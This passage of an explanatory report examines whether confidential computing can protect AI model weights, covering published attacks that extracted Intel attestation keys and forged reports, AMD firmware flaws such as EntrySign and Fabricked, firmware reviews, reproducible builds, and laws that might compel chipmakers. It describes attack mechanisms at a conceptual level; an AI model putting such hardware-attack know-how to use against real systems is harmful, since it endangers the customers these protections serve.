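Four weeks later, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the work to current servers with DDR5 memory and to TDX in *TEE.fail*. Their equipment again cost less than $1,000, although earlier estimates for this kind of attack had run to about $170,000. They extracted the PCK from a machine with Intel's best possible status, "UpToDate", and could then sign any SGX or TDX report. One of their forged TDX quotes verified as UpToDate even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

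A third-party quoting enclave would not have helped, because the researchers took the key from Intel's provisioning certification enclave, which all SGX and TDX attestation depends on.

The stolen Intel key also undermined NVIDIA's attestation, although nobody had stolen an NVIDIA key. A customer relies on software inside the confidential virtual machine to confirm that a GPU is attached to her own server, and she trusts that software because of the Intel report. Once they could forge the Intel report, Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They did this with an application that hosted programming notebooks and a front end for a large language model, both built on dstack, a toolkit from the blockchain company Phala Network. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

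The results for AMD were narrower. On the new Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted a signing key that belonged to software inside a confidential virtual machine. This leak of customer data is serious, but it doesn't let anyone forge AMD's attestation reports.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both replied on October 28, 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as the platforms involved, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack in the wild.

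The chipmakers' position is reasonable if the attacker has to tamper with the machine that holds the data, because a stranger cannot easily enter a large cloud provider's data centre and attach equipment to a server. But an attacker can take a key from a server he owns and use it without access to the machine that holds the data. The customer may be unable to tell which machine a report came from. The Ritual employee's essay points out that a TDX report from Google's cloud carries no Google signature, so somebody could run Google's published firmware in a basement and produce a report that looks the same.

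Blockchain networks were especially exposed because many of them admitted any machine that passed attestation and then sent it their secrets, so an attacker didn't have to redirect any traffic. A developer using a conventional cloud is safer, as long as she is right to trust her provider.

An update is unlikely to fix the problem. The weakness lies in how the processor encrypts memory, and Intel told the researchers that microcode cannot change that part of the hardware. A security update would give each chip a new PCK and make a stolen one out of date, but an attacker who still had the server could repeat the extraction.

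Customers can protect themselves by accepting only specific chips they know are in secure buildings, or by requiring evidence of a machine's location. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such checks. Intel has also published the Platform Ownership Endorsement scheme, in which a data centre operator signs a statement that it controls a given machine. Resetting the machine gives it a new identifier and invalidates the old statement, so forgeries under the old identity would fail. When the Ritual employee wrote the essay, Intel had not yet released the tools for the scheme.

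### A weakness in the signature algorithm

An attacker who could quickly compute a private key from its public key would not need to steal one. For ECDSA, this means recovering the private key d from the public key Q = d × G. Every certificate contains its public key, so such a method would put every ECDSA key in the system at risk, and there would be no theft to detect.

Intel would be the most exposed to an attacker who could break only ECDSA, because its whole attestation chain uses ECDSA, including the root. The same attacker would have to forge AMD's chips one at a time, because AMD's root and intermediate keys use RSA. An attacker who could break only RSA would get AMD's root keys, but Intel's attestation certificates would remain sound.

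Breaking the mathematics behind ECDSA or RSA could also expose past sessions, which a stolen signing key cannot do. The usual methods for agreeing on encryption keys over the internet rely on the same mathematics. An attacker who had recorded the developer's upload and the message containing her decryption key might be able to decrypt both.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased AI models. They did not name any algorithm. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms from the US standards agency NIST based on different mathematics. It is unclear from the statement whether the signatures used in attestation are affected.

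Three days earlier, the US signals intelligence agency, the NSA (2026), had advised operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum algorithms. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to swap algorithms as the real measure of readiness. Firmware signing and hardware roots of trust are among the agency's top priorities, according to *The NSA Urges Faster PQC Migration* (Ishikiriyama, 2026), a notice from a company that sells post-quantum firmware signing.

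Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Processors take longer to change because some of the cryptography is physically part of the chip.

The attestation key may be the easier part to replace, because new firmware could in principle derive a post-quantum key from the same fused secret. On the AMD processors that the Berlin team studied, updatable firmware already performs the last steps of the derivation. AMD would still have to certify a new key for every chip, and every verifier would need new software. Report formats might also have to change, since the new signatures are much longer. ML-DSA-87 signatures, from one of the NIST schemes, are 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for ECDSA on the P-384 curve.

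The check on firmware is harder to replace. Those same AMD chips use an RSA key to verify the firmware they load, and the code for this check is in read-only memory. If RSA were broken, an attacker who controlled the host could sign firmware that the chip would accept, and that firmware could read the secrets from which the attestation key is derived. A post-quantum attestation key on such a chip would therefore provide little assurance. Updating before RSA was broken wouldn't solve this, because the chip would still accept RSA signatures.

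The lasting remedy is a new processor whose first boot code checks post-quantum signatures, as some recent designs do. Customers would then have to decide whether to refuse reports from the older servers their providers were still using.

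## Can outsiders check a processor's closed firmware?

Outsiders can only partly check a processor's closed firmware. Researchers have studied some of the chipmakers' firmware and found serious flaws, which AMD and Intel then fixed. But much of the code is still closed. Even where a chipmaker publishes source code, customers usually can't confirm that their server runs firmware built from it. A mistake can therefore go unnoticed for years, and so could a deliberate alteration.

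### The code a customer cannot see

A rented AI server runs several programs that the chipmakers wrote and signed.

| Code | What it could do if faulty or malicious | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|
| Microcode | Change what the processor's instructions do, even inside a protected machine | Very little, and Intel encrypts its updates |
| AMD Secure Processor firmware | Decrypt protected machines and sign false reports | Incomplete source for one version |
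| Intel TDX module | Read the protected machines it manages | Source code |
| Intel's start-up checks | Approve an unsafe memory configuration | Almost nothing |
| Intel management engine | Interfere with the server from outside its operating system | Almost nothing |
| NVIDIA GPU firmware | Expose the weights in the GPU's memory and sign false reports | Very little |

The AMD Secure Processor is a small Arm processor on the same chip as the main cores. It starts before them and prepares the memory. Later it creates and shuts down protected virtual machines and produces their attestation reports. Intel divides this work between the TDX module, which runs on the main cores and manages the protected machines, and separate start-up code, which checks that the motherboard's firmware has configured the server safely.

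Intel's management engine is a security coprocessor that works independently of the operating system. On servers, its firmware is a version called Server Platform Services. Intel does not list the engine among TDX's trusted components, so memory encryption should keep it out of a protected machine, just as it keeps out the host. AMD's Secure Processor, by contrast, can decrypt a protected machine's memory.

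Attestation identifies some of this code but can't show what it does. An AMD report gives firmware version numbers, and an Intel quote includes a fingerprint of the TDX module. If the developer sees that her server runs version 1.55.40 of AMD's firmware, she can tell that AMD signed a program with that number, but not whether the program has a security flaw. This was the case with two flaws in AMD's products.

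### A signature check that relied on a published key

A processor should load new microcode only if the chipmaker has signed it. In September 2024, Google told AMD that an outsider could get around this check on AMD's processors. The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, affected every generation since the first Zen chips of 2017, so it had existed for about seven years.

The chip recognises AMD's public key, and the microcode that AMD has signed, by computing a short fingerprint of each. The security developer Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, reproduces Google's account of what went wrong. AMD should have used a hash function, which has no secret key. It used CMAC, which is meant for parties who share one. In simplified form, CMAC works through the data block by block:

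new value = AES(secret key, old value ⊕ next block)

AES is a standard encryption method, ⊕ combines two strings of bits, and the last value is the fingerprint. Anyone who knows the secret key can compute every intermediate value and work out how to alter the data without changing the fingerprint, which a good hash function would prevent.

Every chip needed the key to run the check, so extracting it from one chip would expose all the others that used it. Google found that the key was already public. It was an example key from the appendix of a NIST technical publication, and AMD had used it from Zen 1 until at least Zen 4. With this key, Google could create public keys that the chip accepted as AMD's, without needing AMD's signing key.

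Google demonstrated the flaw with a microcode patch that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4, according to heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability*. Programs use random numbers to create encryption keys, so a malicious host could use a similar patch to weaken keys made inside a protected machine. AMD accepted that malicious microcode could destroy the machine's confidentiality and integrity. The attack requires administrator rights on the host, which a cloud provider already has.

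AMD sent its customers a fix on December 17, 2024, and the two companies disclosed the flaw on February 3, 2025. News of the flaw had already leaked in January, when the computer maker ASUS briefly listed the fix on a download page. The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updates the Secure Processor so the new check is in place before the main cores can load any microcode. A customer can confirm through attestation that her server has the fix.

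The repair has taken much longer to reach every machine. AMD did not add its newest generation, Zen 5, to the list of affected products until April 2025. A year later, Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) still warned that an operating system update could not fully fix the problem. The server's owner also has to install new start-up firmware from the manufacturer, and a server without it can't load AMD's latest microcode.

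The flaw has also helped researchers study AMD's microcode. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes loading custom microcode onto unpatched chips and examining the code stored permanently inside them. Outsiders therefore learned some of what they know about this code through a security hole, and they will lose that access as owners patch their machines.

Intel's microcode has had its own failures. According to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, a researcher named Ermolov extracted an SGX root key from Gemini Lake, a line of low-cost Intel PC chips, in March 2026 by running his own microcode. The key is in the chip's fuses, so Intel cannot replace it. Gemini Lake is not a server product, so the extraction does not directly threaten the developer's rented machine.

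### Fabricked

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde broke SEV-SNP on a Zen 5 server using only software. Their attack targets the Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD processor that carries data between the cores, memory and other devices. The motherboard's start-up firmware configures part of this network. AMD treats that firmware as untrusted because a cloud provider can replace it, and relies on the Secure Processor to check the configuration before it turns on SEV-SNP.

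AMD's firmware did not check that the start-up firmware had locked the network's routing settings. Researchers at ETH Zurich could therefore change the routing while the Secure Processor was setting up the table that records the owner of each page of memory. The Secure Processor's entries never reached the table, and the host could then write to it.

Write access to the table gave the researchers two ways to defeat the protection. They could switch a protected machine into debug mode after it had passed attestation, which let the host read and change all its memory. The switch took an average of 1.59 milliseconds across 1,006 trials. Google's engineers had suggested this use of debug mode in an earlier review, but it required a way to write to the table. The researchers could also replace the measurement in an attestation report, which worked every time and made a modified virtual machine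 appear to be the one the customer expected.

They got AMD's own chip to sign the false report without stealing or forging a key. The developer would have seen a valid signature, current firmware and the right measurement, and would have sent her decryption key.

ETH Zurich reported the flaw on August 3, 2025. AMD released fixes for its main server lines between November 26 and December 15, and published its bulletin, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), on April 14, 2026. The public did not know about the flaw for more than eight months after the report. Customers can now refuse servers whose attested version number is too low. Schlüter and colleagues point out that this normal procedure requires cloud providers to hear about a flaw before their customers, so that they can install the fix, even though the provider may be the attacker in confidential computing.

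It is unclear how long the flaw had existed. AMD says it affects some Zen 5 products, but also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers. If those chips lacked the same check, the flaw goes back to the first generation that supported SEV-SNP. AMD gives it a severity score of 5.9 out of 10. The score is lower because an attacker needs administrative privileges, but SEV-SNP is supposed to keep out a host's administrator.

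### Published source and invited reviewers

In August 2023, AMD announced that it had published the source code for its SEV technology and that customers could "thoroughly review" it (AMD, 2023). In the same announcement, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft more cautiously welcomed the release of "portions" of the firmware. AMD's repository contains the source for one version, 1.55.25, for Zen 4 servers. AMD's licence lets outsiders assess the code, but AMD does not accept contributions.

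Intel has made more of its equivalent code public. In 2023 it published source code for TDX, including the TDX module and the program that loads it, Computer Weekly reported. The module version that Google reviewed in 2025 was also public.

Both companies have invited large cloud providers to review their code.

| Reviewers | What they examined | Duration | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and AMD, 2022 | Secure Processor on Zen 3 servers | "Multiple months" | 19 issues |
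| Google and Intel, 2023 | TDX 1.0, before release | Nine months | 10 vulnerabilities |
| Microsoft and Intel | TDX 1.5 | Four months | 6 vulnerabilities |
| Google and Intel, 2026 | TDX 1.5, mainly two newer features | Five months | 5 vulnerabilities and 35 lesser problems |

For the AMD review, Google's team had access to source code and to production chips for hardware tests (Forshaw, 2022). It found 19 problems, ranging from misused cryptography to memory corruption in the Secure Processor's firmware, and AMD fixed them all. The team read the design and source code manually and used custom programs to feed the firmware unexpected inputs (Google, 2022).

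The first Intel review began with 81 possible routes of attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Audit Finds Vulnerabilities in Intel TDX*. Google Project Zero (2023) reports that Intel fixed the ten confirmed vulnerabilities before the final products came out. The team also identified five places where Intel could add protection. Intel later published the results of its joint review with Microsoft.

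*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) then examined features Intel had added since the first version. Live migration moves a running virtual machine from one server to another. The worst flaw let a malicious host change a machine's status from "migratable" to "debug" during the move and obtain its entire decrypted contents. The host could do this after the machine had passed attestation, the trade publication CRN reported. The effect was much like that of Fabricked, but the cause was different. Valamehr (2026) writes in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* that Intel has patched all five vulnerabilities.

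Google also used this review to test AI tools, including its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, after conventional code-analysis programs had found little. Models have improved a lot since then, so outsiders with access to source code should now be able to review it faster. Attackers can use the same models, and published source code helps them too.

These reviews made the products safer, but a customer should not treat them as proof of security. Google's team had reviewed the Secure Processor on AMD's Zen 3 server chips, known as Milan, with AMD's full cooperation. Four years later, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presented a software-only attack on Milan that extracts the root seed used to derive the chip's attestation key. Anyone who holds such a secret can sign reports for any firmware version. The Berlin researchers had needed physical access to extract one.

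Other academics reported a possible way to run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* explains that the attack requires physical access, which AMD's threat model excludes, but that the company still chose to release extra protections from December 2025.

The reviewers are also not neutral. Google and Microsoft sell confidential computing, which is meant to protect customers from cloud providers, including them. A flaw in the firmware would hurt their business, so they have good reason to want it to be sound. But a customer who doesn't trust Google's cloud gains less from Google's assurance than from source code that she, or someone she chooses, can read.

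Fabricked shows how much researchers' findings depend on access. The Zurich team also considered Intel's processors, but gave up because the relevant checks were proprietary and undocumented. For AMD's chips, it could use public documentation, source code and start-up firmware it could analyse. The published Secure Processor code helped the team locate the debug setting and investigate the flaw's cause. The team still could not tell whether part of the problem was a hardware bug, because checking would have required AMD's confidential designs.

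It is hard to compare Intel and AMD by counting their reported flaws, because the number depends on how hard people have looked and how much they could see. Intel (2026) claims that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware from 2023 to 2025, but Intel is AMD's competitor. For the same reason, a lack of published attacks on Intel's start-up checks is weak evidence that the checks are sound.

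### Matching the source to the chip

Reading source code helps the developer only if her server runs a program made from that source. To check this, an outsider compiles the published code and confirms that the result matches the chipmaker's version bit for bit. This requires a reproducible build, meaning that the same source and tools always produce the same program. If the compiler inserts the date into the file, for example, the two versions can differ even when the source is the same.

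In *They don't care about this* (September 2026), Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues studied 115 applications that run inside TEEs. They excluded 88 because the developers did not provide both source code and something to compare it with. Of the other 27, they reproduced seven using public information and three more with the developers' help. They could not reproduce the remaining 105 applications (about 91%), including the 88 they had excluded.

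Most of the problems they could identify were mundane. One Microsoft framework matched only when the researchers compiled it in a folder with the same name as Microsoft's. Two database and web server products created a new certificate during each build, which changed the measurement. The older version of Secret Network, the blockchain that the WireTap team attacked, contained a secret that outsiders could not reproduce, so its users could read the source but had to trust the developers that the program matched it. Three of the seven commercial projects built with tools designed for reproducibility matched, compared with about 5% of those with no specified build system.

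Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers, and ten said they neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility. The study suggests that developers could fix much of the problem if their customers demanded it.

The study covers applications, and results for the chipmakers' own code are mixed. Intel's SGX software for Linux was one of the seven that matched without help. Similarly, CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave, but it could not match the TDX module in 2025. A match for the module would let the developer compare the fingerprint of her own build with the one in her server's quote.

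AMD's source code release does not let outsiders check its firmware. The source is for an old version and lacks at least one file that the code refers to, which Schlüter and colleagues had to find elsewhere. With a complete release, an outsider could show that the source matches the file AMD distributes. But AMD's attestation reports identify the firmware by version number, so a remote customer would still have to trust that AMD had not signed a second program with the same number. AMD could fix this by adding a fingerprint of the firmware to the report, though the customer would still rely on the hardware to measure the firmware correctly.

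### Does it help to isolate the management engine?

If nobody can inspect firmware, its users can try to limit what it can reach. In a Techzine article, two researchers disagree about how well this works for Intel's management engine. John Goodacre, a professor of computer architecture, directed the British government programme Digital Security by Design. Aurélien Francillon studies firmware backdoors at EURECOM, a French research institute.

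Goodacre argues that the engine can evade a company's defences. It has its own memory and network software and shares the computer's network addresses, so a firewall cannot distinguish its traffic from the computer's own. An encrypted connection from the engine to an attacker would look like a visit to a secure website. He concludes that an active engine on a corporate network undermines all the security software running above it.

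Francillon accepts that the engine is a risk but thinks good network security makes it manageable. He compares the engine to a hidden entrance deep inside a castle, which is useless to an attacker who cannot get through the outer walls. SecNumCloud, the French certification scheme for secure cloud services, requires providers to separate their management systems and divide their networks. Francillon thinks only attackers with great resources and expertise could get through, but Goodacre replies that states have both.

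They agree that network isolation stops weaker attackers but disagree about whether it stops a government. A firewall that lets a server contact only a short list of approved addresses will block a connection to any other address, whichever part of the machine opened it. This answers part of Goodacre's argument, but a state might still get through by taking over an approved address or recruiting someone inside the data centre. Criminals have also shown interest in the engine. The Conti ransomware group developed code to exploit it and hide malware in firmware, according to Techzine.

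Goodacre's evidence is weaker for data centres. His risk analysis covers Intel vPro, a platform for business computers whose remote management feature lets an administrator log in even when the machine is off. The article extends his conclusions to cloud servers without citing Intel documentation for the server version of the firmware. That version may have different network access, so his claims about firewalls need to be confirmed separately for servers.

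Francillon's argument is also limited for users of confidential computing, because the cloud provider controls the network defenses. They can protect the provider from outsiders, but the developer wants protection from the provider, which can change the firewall or let traffic through at any time. On an Intel server, she has to rely on TDX's memory encryption to keep the management engine out of her data. On an AMD server, network isolation would not stop a malicious host from exploiting a flaw in the Secure Processor, because the host communicates with it directly inside the machine.

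## Could a government order a chipmaker to help it?

A government that wanted the developer's weights could try to make the chipmaker certify a fake chip, sign altered firmware or hand over a key. It would also want the company to keep the order secret, because customers who heard about it would stop trusting the hardware. No US statute clearly lets the government force a chipmaker to do these things. Australia's law covers companies that make components for computer equipment, and China's applies to every organisation in the country.

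Legislators wrote most of these laws with telephone and internet companies in mind. For each law, the main questions are whether it covers chipmakers and whether the help it requires could include signing something false.

| Law | Does it cover a chipmaker? | What help could it require? | Can it require silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISA Section 702 (US) | Not by name, but perhaps through the online services it runs | Help with collecting communications; untested for keys and firmware | Yes |
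| CLOUD Act (US) | Only for cloud or communication services it runs | Existing data and records | Sometimes, by separate court order |
| All Writs Act (US) | Possibly | Possibly any of these acts, but courts have disagreed about new code | Sometimes, if a court seals the case |
| Investigatory Powers Act (UK) | Doubtful | Removing protection that the company itself applied | Yes |
| Assistance and Access Act (Australia) | Yes | Help against a particular target, but no "systemic weakness" | Yes |
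| National Intelligence Law (China) | Yes, in China | Support for intelligence work, with no clear limit | Yes |

### Section 702 and the "explicit" claim

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. A special court approves the procedures for up to a year at a time but does not approve each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an estimated 349,823 targets for 2025. If the developer is French and works in Paris, the agencies could lawfully target her if they expect to obtain foreign intelligence.

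The agencies can send their orders, called directives, only to an "electronic communication service provider". Until 2024, this meant telephone companies, email and messaging services, cloud providers and other communication services with access to people's messages. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) then widened the definition to include "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that is or may be used to carry or store communications. Hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt.

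The definition in this law does not mention manufacturers, hardware or chips. Techzine's *Europe's sovereign cloud has a blind spot* reports that hardware manufacturers "explicitly" fall within the law, but quotes no statutory text for this.

A chipmaker might still be covered implicitly. Before the bill passed, the law firm ZwillGen's *FISA 702 Reauthorization Amendments* (2024) noted that the bill dropped the word "communication" from "communication service provider". Access to equipment would then be enough to meet the definition, which the firm thought could include landlords, delivery staff and cleaning contractors.

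A company that only sold chips would have a good defence, since it provides goods and has no access to them after the sale. But the chipmakers also run online services. NVIDIA checks GPU reports, Intel hosts a verifier, and AMD's servers issue certificates on request. A government lawyer could argue that these services make the chipmakers service providers, and that the computers running them store electronic communications. No published court decision settles the point.

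In a letter to Senate leaders, Attorney General Merrick Garland (2024) committed the Justice Department to applying the new definition "exclusively" to one type of service provider. A company of that type had persuaded the surveillance court that the old definition didn't cover it. The department said very few companies provided that type of service, promised to name them to Congress in a classified appendix, and offered to report every six months on how it used the definition.

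The type of service is still officially secret, although the New York Times reported that it was data centres for cloud computing. If that report is right, the promise excludes chipmakers.

The Brennan Center (2024), a legal research institute, and other civil liberties groups objected in a joint letter that the definition covers almost any US business, because nearly all provide some service and have phones, computers or wifi routers. They also pointed out that the department's commitment "cannot and will not bind future administrations", and a new administration took office nine months later.

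Congress has done little to make the promise binding. *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (Warner, 2024) records the Senate intelligence committee's intent that the government use the definition narrowly. But Warner made the statement on May 2, after the law had passed, and courts give such statements little weight.

The committee also proposed a binding limit, which Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP provision narrowed but remains classified* reproduces. It would have restricted directives under the new wording to the type of service in the court case, and required the government to tell the court which equipment it wanted to access and what help it needed. Congress appears to have dropped the proposal, since senators introduced new bills in 2026 to narrow or repeal the definition.

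### What a directive could demand

If a court decided that AMD was a provider, the government could use Section 702 to demand "all information, facilities, or assistance" needed to collect the target's communications. A chip's secret key could count as information, and signing altered firmware as assistance. The weights might not be a communication, but the encrypted messages that carry them to the server probably are.

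AMD could reply that Congress meant companies to give access to their own systems, not to help break into a customer's server. It could also point out that a directive must interfere as little as possible with the service the target receives. Both arguments are reasonable, but AMD would have to make them in a secret court. The duty of silence is much clearer, because the statute requires companies to help in a way that protects the secrecy of the collection.

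The surveillance court does not routinely approve the technical details of each directive. The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Ron Wyden and three colleagues, has a section on court supervision of demands for technical assistance and another that would repeal the 2024 definition.

### An expired law that still works

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain in force until their own expiry dates. The FISA court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying one, and companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits. Lawmakers have said that the court approved a one-year certification in March 2026. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers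 Before New Congress* (2026) reports that collection can therefore continue until March 17, 2027.

It is less clear whether the government could use this certification to send a directive to a company that had never received one. The government could argue that it can, because the transition rules preserve the court's authorisation as well as the directives issued under it.

In November, the leading Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress takes over in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to do so through the annual defence bill. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal.

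Congress is mainly debating whether to require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. That would not help a developer in Paris, to whom the law's definition of a provider matters more. One bill, H.R. 8035, would renew the law unchanged, while another, S. 3893, would require warrants and narrow the definition.

If Congress lets Section 702 expire, the agencies will need an individual court order for each target. They will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which most AI developers are not. But these orders can require help from a wider group. The U.S. Code says a "landlord, custodian, or other person" may have to assist, so the government wouldn't need to prove that a chipmaker is a communication service provider. The expiry could thus make it harder to target a developer but easier to involve the developer's chipmaker.

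### The CLOUD Act

European debates about American cloud companies often centre on the CLOUD Act of 2018. It requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control" even if they store it outside the United States. It covers communication services and companies that offer computing or storage to the public.

The Act gives the US government little power over a chipmaker's signatures. It concerns data that a provider already has, so it does not require anyone to forge a certificate or write firmware. A root key is also not a customer record. If the police demanded the weights from the developer's cloud provider, the provider could hand over only the encrypted copy.

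The chipmakers' records about their customers are more exposed to government orders. If NVIDIA's attestation service counts as computing offered to the public, American investigators with the right court order could obtain any IP addresses and GPU certificates it had collected, including those stored abroad, but not the model weights.

### Apple's refusal

The closest public precedent for a government forcing a company to write firmware is a dispute between Apple and the FBI over an iPhone. In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock the phone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino. The FBI wanted a special version of the phone's operating system that would not erase the data after too many wrong passcodes and would let a computer try passcodes quickly. Only Apple could provide it, because iPhones load only software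 that Apple has signed.

The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In 1977, the Supreme Court used the same law to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavily the order burdened it and whether the government needed its help.

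Apple refused. It estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write the software, and argued that forcing it to write code would violate its right to free speech. It also warned that other governments would make the same demand. The FBI replied that the software could be limited to that one phone.

Government lawyers added that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key instead, which would mean less work for its engineers. The government withdrew the case in March 2016 after someone else unlocked the phone, so no higher court ruled on it. A magistrate judge in New York had rejected a similar request in a drug case.

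Confidential computing is closely comparable, because a chipmaker could likewise write altered firmware that runs only on a chip with a particular identifier. Certifying a false chip would be even less of a burden, since it takes one signature and no new code. In that case, AMD couldn't use Apple's argument that compliance would take weeks of engineering. It would have to argue that compliance would damage its business, or that the government can't make a company sign a false statement.

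The government may also ask for keys directly. In 2013, the FBI was investigating a user of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, and obtained orders for the private keys that protected all its customers' connections. The owner first supplied them as a printout in nearly illegible type. A court fined him $5,000 a day until he handed over a usable copy, and he then closed the service. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, but mainly because he hadn't raised his objections properly in the lower court. Lavabit also ran the system the FBI wanted to monitor, whereas a chipmaker doesn't run the developer's server.

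American constitutional law might protect some users. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that forcing cloud companies to provide access to user data may be an unconstitutional search, particularly when users have protected it with encryption and confidential computing. This would help an American developer more than a French one, because in 1990 the Supreme Court refused to apply the same constitutional protection to a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico.

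### Britain and Australia

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets a minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval, send a company a "technical capability notice". The notice can require the company to be able to remove encryption it applied itself, and the company may not reveal that the notice exists.

In January 2025, according to press reports, the British government used this power to demand that Apple give it access to encrypted iCloud backups, including those of users outside Britain. Apple had designed the strongest form of these backups so that it could not read them. It withdrew that option from British users in February and challenged the notice before a tribunal, which refused to keep the basic facts of the case secret. The US Director of National Intelligence announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but the Financial Times reported in October that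 it had issued a new notice covering only British users.

The Act applies to telecommunications operators, which it defines broadly enough to include online services such as iCloud. A chipmaker fits this definition less easily, although its online attestation services might qualify. The chipmaker could also argue that it does not apply the encryption, since the processor does this for the customer with a key the company never sees.

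A chipmaker would find it difficult to copy Apple's response. Apple could switch off a feature for one country and tell users there that they no longer had it. AMD could stop certifying chips for British data centres, but a notice about a British target might apply to a server in any country.

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 covers chipmakers much more clearly. It applies to companies that make or supply components for equipment likely to be used in Australia, or that develop or update software. The authorities can issue a notice requiring a company to use an ability it already has or to build a new one. Revealing the notice without permission can lead to five years in prison.

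The Act bars any notice that would require a company to build a "systemic weakness" into its protection, meaning one that affects "a whole class of technology". A weakness introduced only into devices connected with a particular person does not count as systemic, unless it creates a material risk that outsiders could access other people's secure information.

This limit should make it unlawful to demand a copy of Intel's root key, which covers far more than one target. It might not prevent a demand for a single false certificate for one operation, which would put only the intended victim at risk as long as the authorities kept the matching private key safe. Whether the limit ruled out altered firmware would depend on how Intel wrote the firmware. If it ran on every server of the same model, anyone who stole a copy could use it against other customers. The government could argue that the weakness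 was selective if the firmware ran on only one chip.

Australia would still have to enforce the notice against an American company whose keys and engineers are mostly outside Australia. It could fine the company's Australian business, but it couldn't easily make someone in California sign a certificate.

### China's reporting rule

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep that work secret. It does not limit this duty to communication companies or define what help the state can request. The law does require intelligence work to follow other Chinese laws, which Chinese officials have cited as a safeguard, but a Chinese chipmaker would have little prospect of challenging an intelligence agency in court. The law would matter most to users of Chinese processors, since Intel, AMD and NVIDIA can keep their signing keys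 outside China.

A second Chinese rule could weaken attestation without anyone forging a signature. Since September 2021, companies that provide hardware or software in China have had to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. They generally cannot publish the details before a fix is available. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had access to reports made under the rule.

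AMD took almost four months to begin releasing fixes for the Fabricked attack. If AMD's Chinese business had to report such a flaw within two days, Chinese intelligence could have months to use it before customers had a fix. It is uncertain how the reporting rule applies when a foreign company's engineers learn about a flaw outside China.

### Pressure without an order

A government can also influence a chipmaker without using any of these laws. In August 2025, the US government agreed to buy about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion. The money came from $5.7 billion in manufacturing grants it had promised Intel but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion for a programme to make secure chips for the military. Intel therefore depended on the government for money and contracts even before the deal.

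The agreement gives the government no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. With limited exceptions, it must vote its shares as the board recommends. Under these terms, it can't use the shares to obtain a key. Still, Intel's managers have reasons to please such a large shareholder, especially one that also regulates their exports. heise's *Intel-Chips* notes that some "sovereign" clouds rely on Intel's TDX and advises customers to check who ultimately holds the keys to their data.

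Export licences give the US government influence over all three companies. In August 2025, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for export licences, so the government can obtain large concessions through licensing without a new law. It has not published any request for help with attestation, although some American lawmakers want chipmakers to build location checks into exported chips.

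The chipmakers also have strong reasons to resist. About three-quarters of Intel's revenue in 2024 came from outside the United States, and Intel warned investors that government ownership could hurt its foreign business. Proof that Intel had forged even one certificate would do far more damage. The US government also runs its own systems on these processors, so if it demanded a root key and the key leaked, those systems would be at risk. Requesting one false certificate would be safer for both the government and the chipmaker, and harder to discover.

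### Does the lack of a public case mean much?

No government is publicly known to have forced a chipmaker to subvert attestation. This is some evidence that it hasn't happened, but such an order could have been kept secret, and the less likely it was to become public, the weaker the evidence is.

Suppose somebody starts with a 10% belief that a government has issued such an order. If she thinks that three out of four such orders would have become public by now, the lack of any public case should reduce her belief to about 3%:

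(0.10 × 0.25) ÷ (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) ≈ 0.027

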